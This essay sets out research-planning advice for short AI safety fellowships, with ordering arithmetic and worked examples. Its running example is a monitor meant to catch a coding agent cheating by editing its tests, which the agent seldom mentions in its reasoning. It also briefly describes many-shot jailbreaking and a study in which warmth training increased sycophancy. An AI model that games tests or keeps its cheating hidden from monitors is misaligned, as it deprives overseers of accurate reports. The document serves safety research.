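# Testing the Core Hypothesis First in Short AI Safety Research Fellowships

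## What the advice says and the fellowships it is given in

In AI safety research fellowships, newcomers work full-time under an experienced mentor on a research project about how to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm. The shorter fellowships last 9 to 13 weeks. Several mentors give similar advice about how to begin. They tell fellows to find the claim that the whole project depends on and run the smallest experiment that could show it to be false, before building infrastructure or writing the paper.

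Suppose a fellow wants to build a monitor for an AI coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs on its own. The monitor is a second model that reads the agent's written reasoning and raises an alarm when the agent is about to cheat, for instance by editing the tests its program has to pass. The fellow spends five weeks writing two hundred coding tasks and building a secure environment to run them in and a dashboard for the results. In week six the fellow runs the monitor for the first time, and it catches almost nothing because the agent seldom mentions cheating in its reasoning. The fellow could have had a fair idea of this within a day or two by borrowing a dozen tasks on which other people had already caught agents cheating and reading the reasoning by hand.

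This project's *core hypothesis* is that the written reasoning reveals the cheating. A core hypothesis is the claim that, if false, would leave the project without a point. The tasks may also be too easy, or the environment may crash, but a fellow can fix those problems and still have a project. *De-risking* is a broader term for getting early evidence, with little effort, on whether part of a project can work, before doing that part in full. A researcher can de-risk a dataset or a training run as well as a hypothesis. Testing the core hypothesis first means starting with the one part whose failure later work cannot fix.

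### Three programmes in 2026

MATS Research, an educational nonprofit, runs the largest of the three programmes considered here. Its summer 2026 cohort was its biggest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. The mentors work outside MATS, at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, and messages between meetings. The mentor knows the field and usually proposes or approves the project. A research manager on MATS's staff meets most fellows and mentors weekly, tracks progress, and helps with research strategy and with getting unstuck.

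The summer cohort had 12 weeks and the autumn cohort 10. The winter 2027 cohort will have 12, from 19 January to 10 April. MATS offered each summer fellow a compute budget (for rented processors and paid access to commercial models) of $12,000 for the whole programme, and each autumn fellow $8,000 a month. For winter it promises up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks, which over 12 weeks could come to more than three times the summer total. Afterwards fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months with funding and mentorship, and roughly 80% of applicants get one. MATS put the share of all fellows who continue at about 75% in its summer call and over 80% in its autumn call.

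LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) puts its fellows into teams of three or four under one supervisor. The programme lasts 13 weeks. In week 0, fellows study and criticise a handful of proposed projects and then state their preferences. Over the other 12 weeks, each team writes a paper and submits it as a preprint, workshop paper or conference paper. The summer 2026 cohort ran from 20 July to 16 October with a stipend of £11,000, which was raised to £15,000 for the cohort that starts in January 2027. Neither cohort's call for applications gives a compute budget or offers an extension, though many past fellows went on working with their supervisors.

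Pivotal Research runs the shortest programme, which lasts 9 weeks and is also in London. Its third-quarter cohort of 2026 ran from 29 June to 28 August. Each fellow meets one-to-one with an outside mentor every week and gets weekly help from a research manager, including with scoping the project. Pivotal takes governance and policy projects as well as technical ones, and counts a policy brief as a result just as it does a paper. For its early 2026 cohort, it offered £2,500 or more for compute and reported that about 70% of recent fellows had continued on funded extensions of up to six months. By the time of the third-quarter call, about 90% of extension applications were succeeding.

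### How many weeks are left for experiments

Fellows have less time for research than these lengths suggest, because some of it goes to choosing a project. LASR sets aside one week for this. At MATS it depends on the mentor. Some mentors assign the project, while fellows in the Anthropic stream, a pool of mentors who share their applicants, hear project pitches at the start and then have about a week to try projects out, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page. Pivotal's calls don't specify a period. GovAI, a governance institute, allows two weeks for choosing and ten for work in its own fellowship, according to its job advertisement *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. Allowing one week for choosing a project is therefore slightly optimistic.

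Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who supervises MATS fellows, estimates in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) that writing the paper takes a further two to four weeks or more, and towards the longer end for a first paper. It takes this long partly because researchers who already have their main results find, as they write, that the argument needs experiments they have not run. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another MATS mentor, says in *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) that he typically recommends his fellows start the write-up a month before a conference deadline.

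The weeks left for experiments are then the length of the programme, minus one week for choosing, minus the weeks for the paper:

| Programme | Length | After choosing a project | With a two-week paper | With a four-week paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| MATS, summer 2026 and winter 2027 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| LASR Labs | 13 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

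For someone writing a first paper, the last column is the one to plan by, though even it may be optimistic, since Perez's estimate is "2-4+" weeks. Perez also advises researchers to keep frequently run experiments under about 16 hours, so that they can run them overnight and look at the results in the morning. At one round per working day, four weeks allow about twenty rounds.

The fellow with the monitor spent five weeks building. At Pivotal, where writing the paper takes four weeks, the time for experiments would have run out before the monitor had run once. In a 12-week MATS cohort, the same fellow would have had two weeks left to think of another project and test it. A LASR team can do more in a week than one person can, because one member can test while another builds. But if the team leaves a false core hypothesis untested for five weeks, it uses up the time of three or four people.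 Larger compute budgets pay for more parallel runs, but they do not reduce the weeks a fellow spends writing tasks that turn out to be useless.

Most MATS and Pivotal fellows get an extension, which gives them considerably more time, so a fellow whose idea fails in week eight can probably still try another. But MATS asks for research potential shown during the main programme, and Pivotal offers extensions for strong projects. An extension also means that a fellow may spend another six months on a wrong idea that nobody has checked.

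### Where the advice comes from

The written advice goes back to Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who later taught at UC Berkeley. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) argued that researchers should order the parts of a project by how much they will learn from each per unit of time, not from easiest to hardest, and supported this with a calculation. He also urged them to look for a quick way to learn whether each part is feasible before carrying any of it out, which he called de-risking. The essay does not discuss fellowships, and its examples come from machine learning and mathematics. Its evidence is mostly his own record. After making little progress for over a year, he changed his method and then finished a project every four months on average, which is longer than any of the three fellowships lasts. He adds that other changes also helped.

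Perez applied the idea to research on language models, where a first test can be as small as one message to a chatbot. He thinks a researcher who takes care to "derisk ideas in the quickest way possible" can learn ten times as much per unit of time, or more. He lists methods to try in order, starting with chatting with a model and ending with training one. His tips also show what a mentor like him wants from a fellow. He puts 70% of the weight on getting ideas to work quickly, which includes being able to design a minimal experiment. In his view, a collaborator who is doing really well discusses an idea one day and reports the next day whether it worked. He often sets the direction for people on their first project, so a new fellow may well be testing the mentor's core hypothesis. Perez limits this advice to highly experimental work on language models and excludes interpretability, the study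 of what goes on inside a model.

In January 2025 John Hughes, an independent researcher who had been a MATS fellow under Perez in 2023, turned the advice into a way of working. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, which Hughes wrote most of and Perez co-wrote, partly for people starting at MATS, distinguishes two modes. In *de-risk mode* a researcher answers the most pressing questions fast, in a notebook (a document for running code piece by piece), with little documentation and no strict coding standards. *Extended project mode* adds structured code, tests and code review, for long collaborations and for expensive runs in which a bug would mean paying twice. They usually start in de-risk mode and switch once an experiment has shown that the idea is feasible. Perez, they write, spends about 75% of his work in de-risk mode. He tried out many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that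 fills a model's prompt with examples of harmful requests being answered, in a notebook of about 50 lines. The engineering guide of Apollo Research, a safety organisation, has a similar pair of modes under other names.

In April 2025, Nanda published a series of posts for interpretability researchers, the group Perez had left out. He divides research into stages, only one of which centres on testing specific hypotheses. The second post, *My Research Process*, gives perhaps the bluntest version of the advice. It calls weeks or months spent on a failed direction one of the largest time sinks possible, and tells researchers to ask, when a direction may be doomed, "how could I discover this as fast as humanly possible?" Nanda's own approach is to work out what a hypothesis confidently predicts, or what basic assumption makes the topic interesting, and test that with the "quickest and dirtiest"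 experiments he can think of. He prefers several such experiments from different angles to one elaborate one.

Perez credits Steinhardt's essay, Nanda links to it, and Hughes and Perez build on Perez's earlier tips, so these should not be counted as four independent discoveries. The later authors add their experience as supervisors, which in Nanda's case covers more than 20 papers and about 60 MATS fellows, but none of them compares fellows who tested the core hypothesis first with fellows who did not.

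### What the programmes themselves tell fellows

The organisations that run the fellowships have published much less about testing the core hypothesis first than the mentors have. Both of LASR's 2026 calls refer applicants to Perez's tips. This is a limited endorsement, because LASR cites the tips to explain how it thinks about and measures technical and research ability, and does not tell its teams to run their projects that way. Week 0 is about which question is worth working on, which is separate from whether the answer will come out as hoped.

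MATS comes closer with a written assignment, the *Research Plan*. The instructions for the summer 2024 cohort call for two to five pages covering, among other things, the threat the project addresses, the planned activities and the main ways the project could fail. The marking scheme awards points for a plan to deal with those failures, and includes a question about how the timeline might change if the planned activities are unsuccessful. A fellow who answers that honestly has done some of the thinking that an early test requires. However, the key assumptions in the marking scheme are those that affect whether the research would reduce the threat, and a project can score well on these even if its core hypothesis is false. The document does not tell fellows to test that hypothesis first. The plan also comes too late to prompt an early test, because MATS fellows traditionally hand it in midway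 through the programme, when a fellow who followed Perez or Nanda would already have had results for weeks.

Of the programmes' own pages, the description of the Anthropic stream at MATS comes closest to the advice. Fellows in that stream get their first week or so to "derisk and trial projects" before they say which they want. This is one group of mentors' own practice, and MATS does not ask it of other streams. Neither LASR nor Pivotal seems to have published a fellows' handbook or mentor guide that states the advice. A fellow at either is most likely to hear it from a mentor or research manager, or to read it in the posts by Perez, Hughes and Nanda.

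## Why the riskiest assumption should be tested first

Most of the mentors who give this advice support it from experience. Steinhardt also gives an argument for it, which applies to projects with several parts that may each fail. He used to do the easy parts first, then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to rethink the whole project, wasting most of his earlier work. Starting with the hardest part doesn't reliably solve this problem, because "hard" can mean either likely to fail or slow to do. A long calculation of a familiar kind is tedious but will almost certainly work, so Steinhardt would leave it until after a short task that the researcher has never tried.

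### What the argument assumes

The argument only works if every part of the project has to succeed. A fellow who has three designs for a monitor and needs only one of them to work shouldn't start with the design most likely to fail. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews the mathematics of both situations. When a system needs all its components, finding out whether it works takes the least effort if the tester starts with the component that needs the least testing effort relative to its chance of failure. When any one component is enough, the tester should start with the one that needs the least effort relative to its chance of success.

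The case for testing the riskiest assumption first also depends on the other work losing most of its value if that assumption fails. If colleagues will use a fellow's set of coding tasks anyway, the fellow loses little by writing the tasks before testing the hypothesis. For the same reason, the relevant risk is the chance of a failure that ends the project, rather than one the fellow can repair. Routine engineering carries little of this risk, even when it is difficult.

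The parts must also differ in risk or length, since otherwise any order is as good as another. If they are equally risky, the quickest should go first. Steinhardt accepts that working from easiest to hardest is correct in that case, but thinks the parts rarely all have the same chance of success.

Finally, the fellow has to be able to test the risky part before finishing the others. Even when that part depends on unfinished work, as training a model depends on having a dataset, the fellow may be able to test it early through what Steinhardt calls de-risking. For example, a researcher can download a few thousand examples and read some of them by hand, and will often learn whether the dataset is suitable long before storing and cleaning all of it. Where there is no such shortcut, the fellow has to choose among the possible orders. Ünlüyurt reports that this problem is NP-complete in general,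 which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But a fellowship project has perhaps five parts, so a fellow can compare the possible orders on paper.

### Steinhardt's two methods

Steinhardt measures how much a researcher learns per unit of time from a part of a project in two ways, which can give different results. In his example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard task takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance.

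One method is to compare the *expected time saved* by each order. If the researcher does the easy task first and it fails, they can skip the 240-minute hard task. The chance of this is 10%, so the expected saving is 24 minutes. Doing the hard task first gives a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, an expected saving of 18 minutes. The easy task should therefore go first, even though the hard task is six times as likely to fail. The order would reverse if the hard task took two hours or the easy task had a 95% chance of success, because either change would reduce the 24 minutes to 12.

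The other method uses the *failure rate*, which is the chance of discovering that a task fails, per unit of time spent on it. Steinhardt assumes here that a failure is equally likely to appear in any minute of work, however long the researcher has already spent. If the rate is λ per minute, the chance of getting through T minutes without a failure is e^(−λT). This must equal p, the task's chance of success, so λ = −ln(p)/T. The rate is −ln(0.9)/30, or about 0.0035 per minute, for the easy task and −ln(0.4)/240, or about 0.0038, for the hard task. The hard task goes first because its rate is higher.

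The answers differ because the methods make different assumptions about when a failure shows itself. Expected time saved assumes that the researcher finds out only at the end, as with a training run that produces a score when it finishes. The failure rate assumes that the bad news can come at any moment, as when a flaw turns up halfway through a proof. A researcher who stops as soon as it comes will spend about 157 minutes on the hard task on average, instead of 240, so trying it first costs less. The average length of the whole attempt, in minutes, works out as follows:

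| When a failure shows itself | Easy task first | Hard task first |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end of a task | 246 | 252 |
| At any moment during a task | 170 | 168.5 |

Either way, the wrong choice wastes a few minutes. Steinhardt says that his numbers are "completely made up" and that both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong. In another of his examples, one task takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, and the other takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. The short task should go first under both methods. The expected saving is 4.2 hours if it does and 0.2 hours if the long task goes first.

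### A rule for any number of parts

Steinhardt thinks that expected time saved becomes unmanageable with more than two tasks, because the researcher would have to compare every possible order. Ten tasks have more than 3.6 million orders. But there is no need to compare them all. Suppose two tasks take times T₁ and T₂ and have chances of success p₁ and p₂. Doing task 1 first takes T₁ + p₁T₂ on average, since the researcher starts task 2 only if task 1 succeeds. The opposite order takes T₂ + p₂T₁. Task 1 should go first when

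T₁ + p₁T₂ < T₂ + p₂T₁,

which rearranges to

(1 − p₁)/T₁ > (1 − p₂)/T₂.

So the task with the higher chance of failure per unit of time goes first. The same comparison applies to any two neighbouring tasks in a longer list, because swapping them changes neither the time spent before them nor the chance of getting past both. If any two neighbours are out of order, swapping them reduces the expected time, so the best list is sorted by (1 − p)/T, from highest to lowest. This is the rule in Ünlüyurt's review for systems that need all their components, with the ratio inverted. Modern Descartes' *Optimal Bureaucracy* (2023), a blog post about software checks, derives the same ordering for a process in which any failure means starting again from the first step, which is closer to the situation of a researcher who revises the plan after a failure and tries again.

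The failure rate turns out to be the same rule if T stands for the time the researcher will actually spend, on average, before finishing or giving up. The hard task has a 60% chance of failure over an average of 157 minutes, which gives 0.0038 again. A fellow therefore needs to estimate how long it will take to find out whether a part works, which may be much less than the time needed to complete it. Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time* applies Steinhardt's methods to business and recommends this estimate. For programming work, its author sometimes expects to meet the obstacle in the first hour of reading and sometimes after half a day of building a prototype. (The author disowned the post in 2023, but because of its comparison between investing time and investing money, which doesn't affect this point.)

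"Riskiest first" is therefore only a rough version of the rule, and it works when the parts of a project take about the same time. A one-day check with a 10% chance of ending the project should come before a month-long task with a 60% chance, if the month-long task produces no result until it is finished.

### What the order is worth in a fellowship

The order of testing can make a large difference, as an invented example shows. A project needs a data pipeline that takes four weeks to build and has a 95% chance of working, and it needs its core hypothesis to hold. The fellow can run a crude test of the hypothesis in one week without the pipeline, and the hypothesis has a 40% chance of passing.

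Building first takes 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 4.95 weeks on average to finish both parts or learn that one has failed, compared with 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6 weeks for testing first. When everything works, both orders take five weeks. Nearly all the difference comes from the 60% of cases in which the hypothesis fails, because a fellow who tests first learns this after one week instead of, usually, five. The 40% is a guess, but the conclusion barely depends on it, since testing first is faster on average as long as the hypothesis has more than a 1.25% chance of failing.

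This comparison treats the one-week test as work that the project needs anyway. Often a crude test is extra work, because the fellow will have to repeat it properly once the pipeline exists. Suppose the proper test then takes one day. Without the crude test, the project takes about 4.2 weeks on average, so a crude test that costs one week saves time only if it has at least a 24% chance of stopping the project. A fellow who is 90% sure of the hypothesis should skip it and build, or find a test that takes a day. (All these figures assume that the crude test gives the right answer.)

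A fellow also cares more about having a result before the programme ends than about the average time. Suppose the fellow has seven weeks for experiments and three unrelated ideas with the odds given above, and each idea needs its own pipeline. Building first leaves time for only one idea, so the chance of a result is 0.95 × 0.4, or 38%. Testing first lets the fellow try all three ideas in three weeks and spend the other four building the pipeline for one that passes. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, and multiplying by 0.95 for the pipeline gives a 74% chance of a result. But if one pipeline can serve all three ideas, the order doesn't affect the chance of a result, because the fellow can also build the pipeline in the first four weeks and test all three ideas in the remaining three.

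### How to find the core hypothesis

To use the rule, a fellow needs a list of the project's parts, and it's easy to leave out the core hypothesis because the fellow takes it for granted. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, calls his technique for finding this hypothesis *vectoring*. Brando Miranda (2026), who teaches it in Stanford's research course CS197, describes it in a draft blog post. As part of the technique, the researcher asks whether the project would fail if the chosen claim were false. If it wouldn't, the researcher has picked the wrong claim.

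When stuck, Miranda maps every open question on paper, with one axis running from known to unknown and the other from unimportant to important. Miranda then works on a question that is both important and unknown, redrawing the map weekly and looking for a question small enough to answer tentatively within a week or two. "Can normal people be responsible for trolling online" is too big because it is the whole project. Miranda narrows it to flagged comments under politically charged articles on CNN's website, where reading thirty comments takes half an hour and gives some direct evidence.

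Choosing the question also divides the work into *core* and *periphery*. The core is whatever must be real for the experiment to answer the question, and the periphery is everything the researcher can fake, borrow or do by hand for now. For the fellow with the monitor, the core is the agent's written reasoning on tasks where it really cheated. The two hundred new tasks, the secure environment and the dashboard are periphery. Steinhardt makes a similar point about prototypes with stand-in components. If one component is the main source of doubt, the researcher may do better to fake all the others.

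Miranda's main example is his paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). *Emergent abilities* are skills that small language models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. The paper argued that these jumps came from the way researchers measured the models. The scoring might exaggerate small differences, the test sets might be too small to detect weak ability, or there might be too few large models to show a gradual rise. Training even one more large model would cost at least a million dollars, by Miranda's estimate, and a bigger test set can mean hiring people to write and check questions. Changing the scoring required only the answers the models had already given.

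Scoring could produce a jump if it counts only perfect answers. Suppose a model has to get five digits right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of a perfect answer rises from 3% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored answers from four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplication and addition problems by the number of wrong tokens, the units in which a model writes, and the sudden jumps became smooth improvement.

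Miranda concludes that the best target is sometimes "the biggest risk you can actually attack this week", which may not be the biggest risk of all. This agrees with the ordering rule, in which a risk counts for less the longer it takes to test. Starting with the easiest test also made sense here because, as Miranda describes them, the three suspects were alternatives, and the team needed only one to explain the jumps. The effort of testing each suspect also depended on the version of the question. New arithmetic problems, for example, are much easier to write than new questions in Persian. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote more arithmetic problems and found that even the smallest models scored above chance.

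The example is limited evidence for vectoring, because Miranda tells it in hindsight about his own prize-winning paper and does not document the order in which the team worked. A quick look at the literature might also have discouraged the team. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already tried partial-credit scores on three tasks, and the jumps remained. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the new scoring because an answer of 2724 to a sum that comes to 9724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested. The quick test produced an influential paper, which is what a fellow wants, but it did not settle the question.

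### Whether it works in practice

There is much less evidence that the advice helps real researchers. Steinhardt changed other habits at the same time, so we can't tell from his record how much reordering his tasks helped. He guesses that sorting tasks by failure rate makes a researcher two to three times as efficient, but gives no measurements.

Nobody seems to have tested this advice on research fellows in a controlled study, and the nearest experiments are on start-ups. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making*, by Gambardella, Camuffo and Cordova, reports a randomised trial that followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. Both groups of founders had ten training sessions. The version of the trial published in 2020 found that founders trained to think like scientists made more radical changes of direction, but found only weak evidence that they dropped more ideas.

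*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined that trial with three new ones in Milan, Turin and London, covering 759 firms in total. The same instructors taught founders in both groups the same business tools and ways of gathering evidence, such as interviews, surveys and experiments. Only the treatment group learned to state a theory of why the business should work, derive hypotheses from it, test them and revise their beliefs. The control group could use the tools however it liked. Research assistants telephoned the founders about once a month, for up to 16 months in Italy and 9 in London.

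About a third of all the firms abandoned their projects. The training made this 9.8 percentage points more likely, and trained founders stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. That average seems to include firms that never stopped, so it reflects how many stopped as well as how soon. Trained founders were also 8.3 points more likely to change direction radically exactly once, and 3.7 points less likely to do so more than twice. They earned about €7,000 more in revenue, but this result is the least certain, because many firms earned nothing, one earned almost €1.5 million, and only the Turin trial found a clear effect on its own.

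These results are some evidence that people who learn to test their hypotheses give up on some projects sooner and do no worse for it, but they are little evidence about which test should come first. Camuffo and colleagues didn't teach anyone to start with the riskiest assumption, and founders in the control group were free to do so. Start-ups also differ from fellowships in what counts as success and how long they have to reach it. Nobody knows how many of the abandoned businesses would have succeeded. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that the training made founders demand stronger evidence before committing to an idea, which would lead them to drop more ideas, including some good ones.

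## How to design a cheap test that can settle the question

A quick experiment is worth running first only if it is a *decisive experiment*, one whose possible results would lead to different decisions about the project. Before running it, the fellow can write down each possible result and what they would do next. If they would carry on as planned whatever the result, they can skip the experiment.

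The fellow with the monitor could write down a decision rule before reading the agent's reasoning in a dozen known cases of cheating. If the reasoning reveals the cheating in eight or more, the fellow would build the monitor. If it does so in three or fewer, the fellow would drop the idea or monitor the agent's actions instead. For anything in between, the fellow would read another dozen. Twelve cases are enough because the fellow only has to tell a good prospect from a hopeless one. If reasoning like this revealed 70% of cheating, the chance of finding three or fewer in twelve would be about 0.2%. If it revealed 20%, the chance of finding eight or more would be under 0.1%. Telling 50% from 40% would take a hundred cases or more. Writing the rule first also makes it harder to lower the threshold after a poor result.

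Nanda tests a confident prediction of the hypothesis to find out quickly whether a research direction is doomed. The test is more useful if a rival explanation predicts a different result, and for each observation he asks which hypothesis makes it more likely. The test should also check the claim directly. In the study of online trolling, the team could have trained a classifier to predict who would troll, but Miranda thinks this would take more resources than reading thirty comments and test the hypothesis less directly.

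### From a chat window to a training run

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez lists ways to test an idea on a language model, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources, and tells researchers to skip one only for a very strong reason. A published result makes it easier to see what each step could have shown. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model on one narrow trait, a warm and friendly manner, also changes its accuracy. They trained five models and found that the warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. A fellow with the same question could have gone through Perez's steps as follows.

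1. **Send 10 to 100 chat messages.** This takes an afternoon and costs almost nothing. The fellow tells a model to be warm, asks it factual questions, and compares the answers with those it gives without the instruction. Perez rewrites the prompt whenever he sees the model misunderstand it. This step can expose questions that are too easy or an instruction that the model ignores. It cannot rule out a modest effect. If the model normally gets 20% of answers wrong, then with 50 questions per version chance alone typically shifts the gap by 8 or 9 points.

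2. **Add one to ten ideal answers to the prompt.** Writing them takes perhaps an hour. If the model still doesn't sound warm, the fellow has learned nothing about accuracy, but knows that the description of warmth needs work.

3. **Fill the prompt with examples.** Now the fellow needs a dataset. Ibrahim and colleagues took replies from real conversations and had them rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. A fellow could make a hundred of these and read them all. If the rewriting introduced factual errors, training on them would teach the model those errors, and it is much cheaper to find this out now.

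4. **Use best-of-N sampling.** The model answers each question N times, and an automatic scorer picks the best answer. Perez thinks 8 samples are all right and 100 are great. With 300 questions and 8 samples, the fellow pays for 2,400 answers but no training. In this case the scorer picks the warmest answer, and the fellow checks whether the warmest answers are wrong more often than randomly chosen ones. The step also exposes a bad scorer, such as one that mostly rewards exclamation marks.

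5. **Fine-tune the model on example answers** (*supervised fine-tuning*). Each run may take hours, and the fellow has to choose a learning rate, a batch size and a number of passes through the data. Perez suggests starting with OpenAI's fine-tuning service because its default settings are good. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth rose sharply over the first two passes and then levelled off, so a first run could be short.

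6. **Use reinforcement learning**, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens those that score well. Perez calls this a last resort because it is slower, uses more compute and needs more complicated code. A fellow in the MATS cohort of January to March 2026 reported that a few others doing it spent over $40,000 on compute in three months. Best-of-N sampling will often reveal a faulty scorer before anyone spends that money.

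The first four steps cannot refute the warmth hypothesis, because it is about training. A model might stay accurate when told to be warm but become less accurate when trained to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues report signs of the trade-off with instructions alone, but a fellow could not have relied on finding them. Perez designed the sequence for "getting models to do something", and a hundred messages may be enough for that kind of project. A fellow who wrote down in advance what they would do after each result would notice that a null result from prompting still leads to fine-tuning. They should therefore spend a day or two on the early steps, to get the questions and scoring right, and then train a small model.

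To keep each run under 16 hours, Perez also suggests using a model with 7 billion parameters instead of 65 billion, shortening the prompts and answers, and cutting the test set to 1,000 items or even 300. He wouldn't go below 300 if researchers want a clean signal. The warmth result shows why he sets a minimum. With the same 20% error rate, two versions typically differ by chance by about 3.5 points at 300 questions each and 1.9 points at 1,000. The 7.4-point effect is therefore about twice the noise at 300 questions and four times the noise at 1,000. Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces the noise further.

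Testing where the effect should be largest also reduces the number of questions needed. If warm models avoid contradicting people, they should do worst when an upset person states a false belief. Ibrahim and colleagues found a gap of 12.1 points when questions included both a false belief and an emotional remark. About 120 such questions would show that gap as clearly as 300 plain ones show the average effect.

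### Ceilings and baselines

A score from a quick test means little without something to compare it to. Steinhardt recommends measuring a *ceiling*, the best performance the system could reach, by cheating on one component, for example by giving the prototype information that the finished system won't have. He also recommends *baselines*, simple or off-the-shelf methods that any new method should beat.

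To estimate how well the monitor could do at best, the fellow can take the second model's place and read the agent's reasoning, knowing exactly where it cheated. If the fellow finds no trace of the cheating, a monitor that doesn't know where to look is unlikely to do better. A baseline could be a search for phrases such as "hard-code the expected output". Suppose the monitor catches 60% of cases. If the phrase search catches 55% and the fellow 90%, the monitor adds little so far but has room to improve. If the search catches 20% and the fellow 65%, the monitor is already close to the best it can do.

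For theoretical projects, Steinhardt suggests running simulations to see whether a result is true, or looking for a small counterexample, before trying to prove it. A counterexample to an intermediate step, or to a similar claim that the same technique would also prove, rules out the proof technique even if the original result is true.

### How often a crude test is wrong

Even a well-designed quick test makes mistakes. Suppose that 40% of a fellow's ideas are true, and that the test passes 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. For 100 ideas, the results would be:

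| | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ideas | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| False ideas | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Of the 50 ideas that pass, 32 are true, so a pass raises the chance that an idea is true from 40% to 64%. A failure lowers it to 16%, because 8 of the 50 ideas that fail are true. These 8 ideas, a fifth of the 40 true ones, are *false negatives*, which a fair trial would have shown to work.

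Whether this test is decisive depends on how confident the fellow was beforehand. Someone who starts out 80% sure of an idea will still be 53% sure after a failure. If 53% is enough for them to go on building, the test won't affect their decision.

The errors also reduce the benefit of testing first. In the earlier example of three ideas and seven weeks, a perfect test gave a 74% chance of a result, against 38% for building first. With this test, at least one idea passes 87.5% of the time, the chosen idea has a 64% chance of being true, and the pipeline works 95% of the time. Multiplying these gives about a 53% chance of a result, which is still better than building first, but by less than half the original margin.

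### When a failure is the test's fault

Steinhardt warns against concluding "I tried X and it didn't work". If X is a broad approach, the researcher has usually tried "an implementation comprising 0.1% of the possible implementations of X". If a method has three parts with ten possible versions each, and works only when all three are right, one experiment tests one of a thousand combinations.

The same arithmetic as in the table shows that such a failure is weak evidence against the idea. Suppose an idea again has a 40% chance of being true, but a first attempt would succeed only 10% of the time if the idea were true, and never if it were false. A failure then lowers the chance from 40% to 37.5%. The attempt may still be worth a day, because a success would prove the idea, but the fellow shouldn't drop the project because the attempt failed.

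Steinhardt's remedy is to ask why the attempt failed. He once spent months on several approaches before realising that they all failed for the same reason, though he had the data to see this after a couple of weeks. The reason may rule out a whole family of attempts, or it may be something the researcher can get around. In his view, losing enthusiasm after a few failures doesn't rule anything out.

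A fine-tuning experiment can fail because the learning rate is wrong, there is too little data, or the code has a bug, so a fellow should check for these problems first. Perez checks that the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, is lower on test data than random guessing would give. Random guessing between two answers gives a loss of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. A fellow studying the warmth question should also check that the training made the model warmer, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with an automatic measure and human ratings. If it didn't, the accuracy figures don't test the hypothesis.

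The choice of questions can also hide a real effect. Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on two standard tests, one of broad knowledge and one of mathematics. A fellow who had picked these tests because they were ready to use would probably have dropped a true hypothesis. The one exception was the smallest model, Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Starting with a small model is therefore risky, because a fellow who tried only Llama-8b couldn't easily tell a specific effect of warmth from general damage to the model.

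Rerunning every failed test is a poor substitute for finding out why it failed. In the example with 100 ideas, retesting the 50 failures would recover about 6 of the 8 true ideas among them but also pass about 13 false ones. Even that assumes the second result is independent of the first, but a bug will produce the same failure again. It makes more sense to retest when the fellow has found something to fix.

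### Boring explanations for a success

False positives are harder to notice at first, because a fellow whose test passed has little reason to look for a mistake. Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are close to useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. One of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that nobody tested a simple, boring explanation. He also wants researchers who rely on individual examples to pick them at random, since it is easy to choose flattering ones unintentionally.

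In the warmth study, the most obvious mundane explanation was that any fine-tuning makes a model worse. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Depending on the model and test, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. A fellow could include this comparison in the first training experiment by adding one more run, and it is the part of the experiment most likely to change the decision. If the cold model gets worse by as much as the warm one, the hypothesis about warmth is doubtful.

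The warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, which could have explained the effect. Adjusting for length reduced it only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

Working fast makes false positives more likely. If a fellow tries three versions of a false idea and each has a 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 66%. The fellow should repeat a successful version on new questions before building on it.

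### Whether ideas in deep learning can be falsified at all

A commenter on Perez's post doubts that Steinhardt's method suits this kind of research. The commenter argues that abstract ideas in deep learning are hard, perhaps impossible, to falsify, and that failing to get one idea to work teaches researchers little that applies to others. In the commenter's view, researchers should try many different approaches quickly to find one deep insight that does generalise. The commenter prefers Bernstein's advice on velocity, which is meant to get researchers out of what he calls the swamp, where they badly want a technique to work and every attempt has failed.

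Perez agrees that speed is valuable but adds that language model researchers should rarely be stuck on a problem. The field moves so quickly that easier results are usually available elsewhere, and being stuck suggests that the easy results on that problem have already been found.

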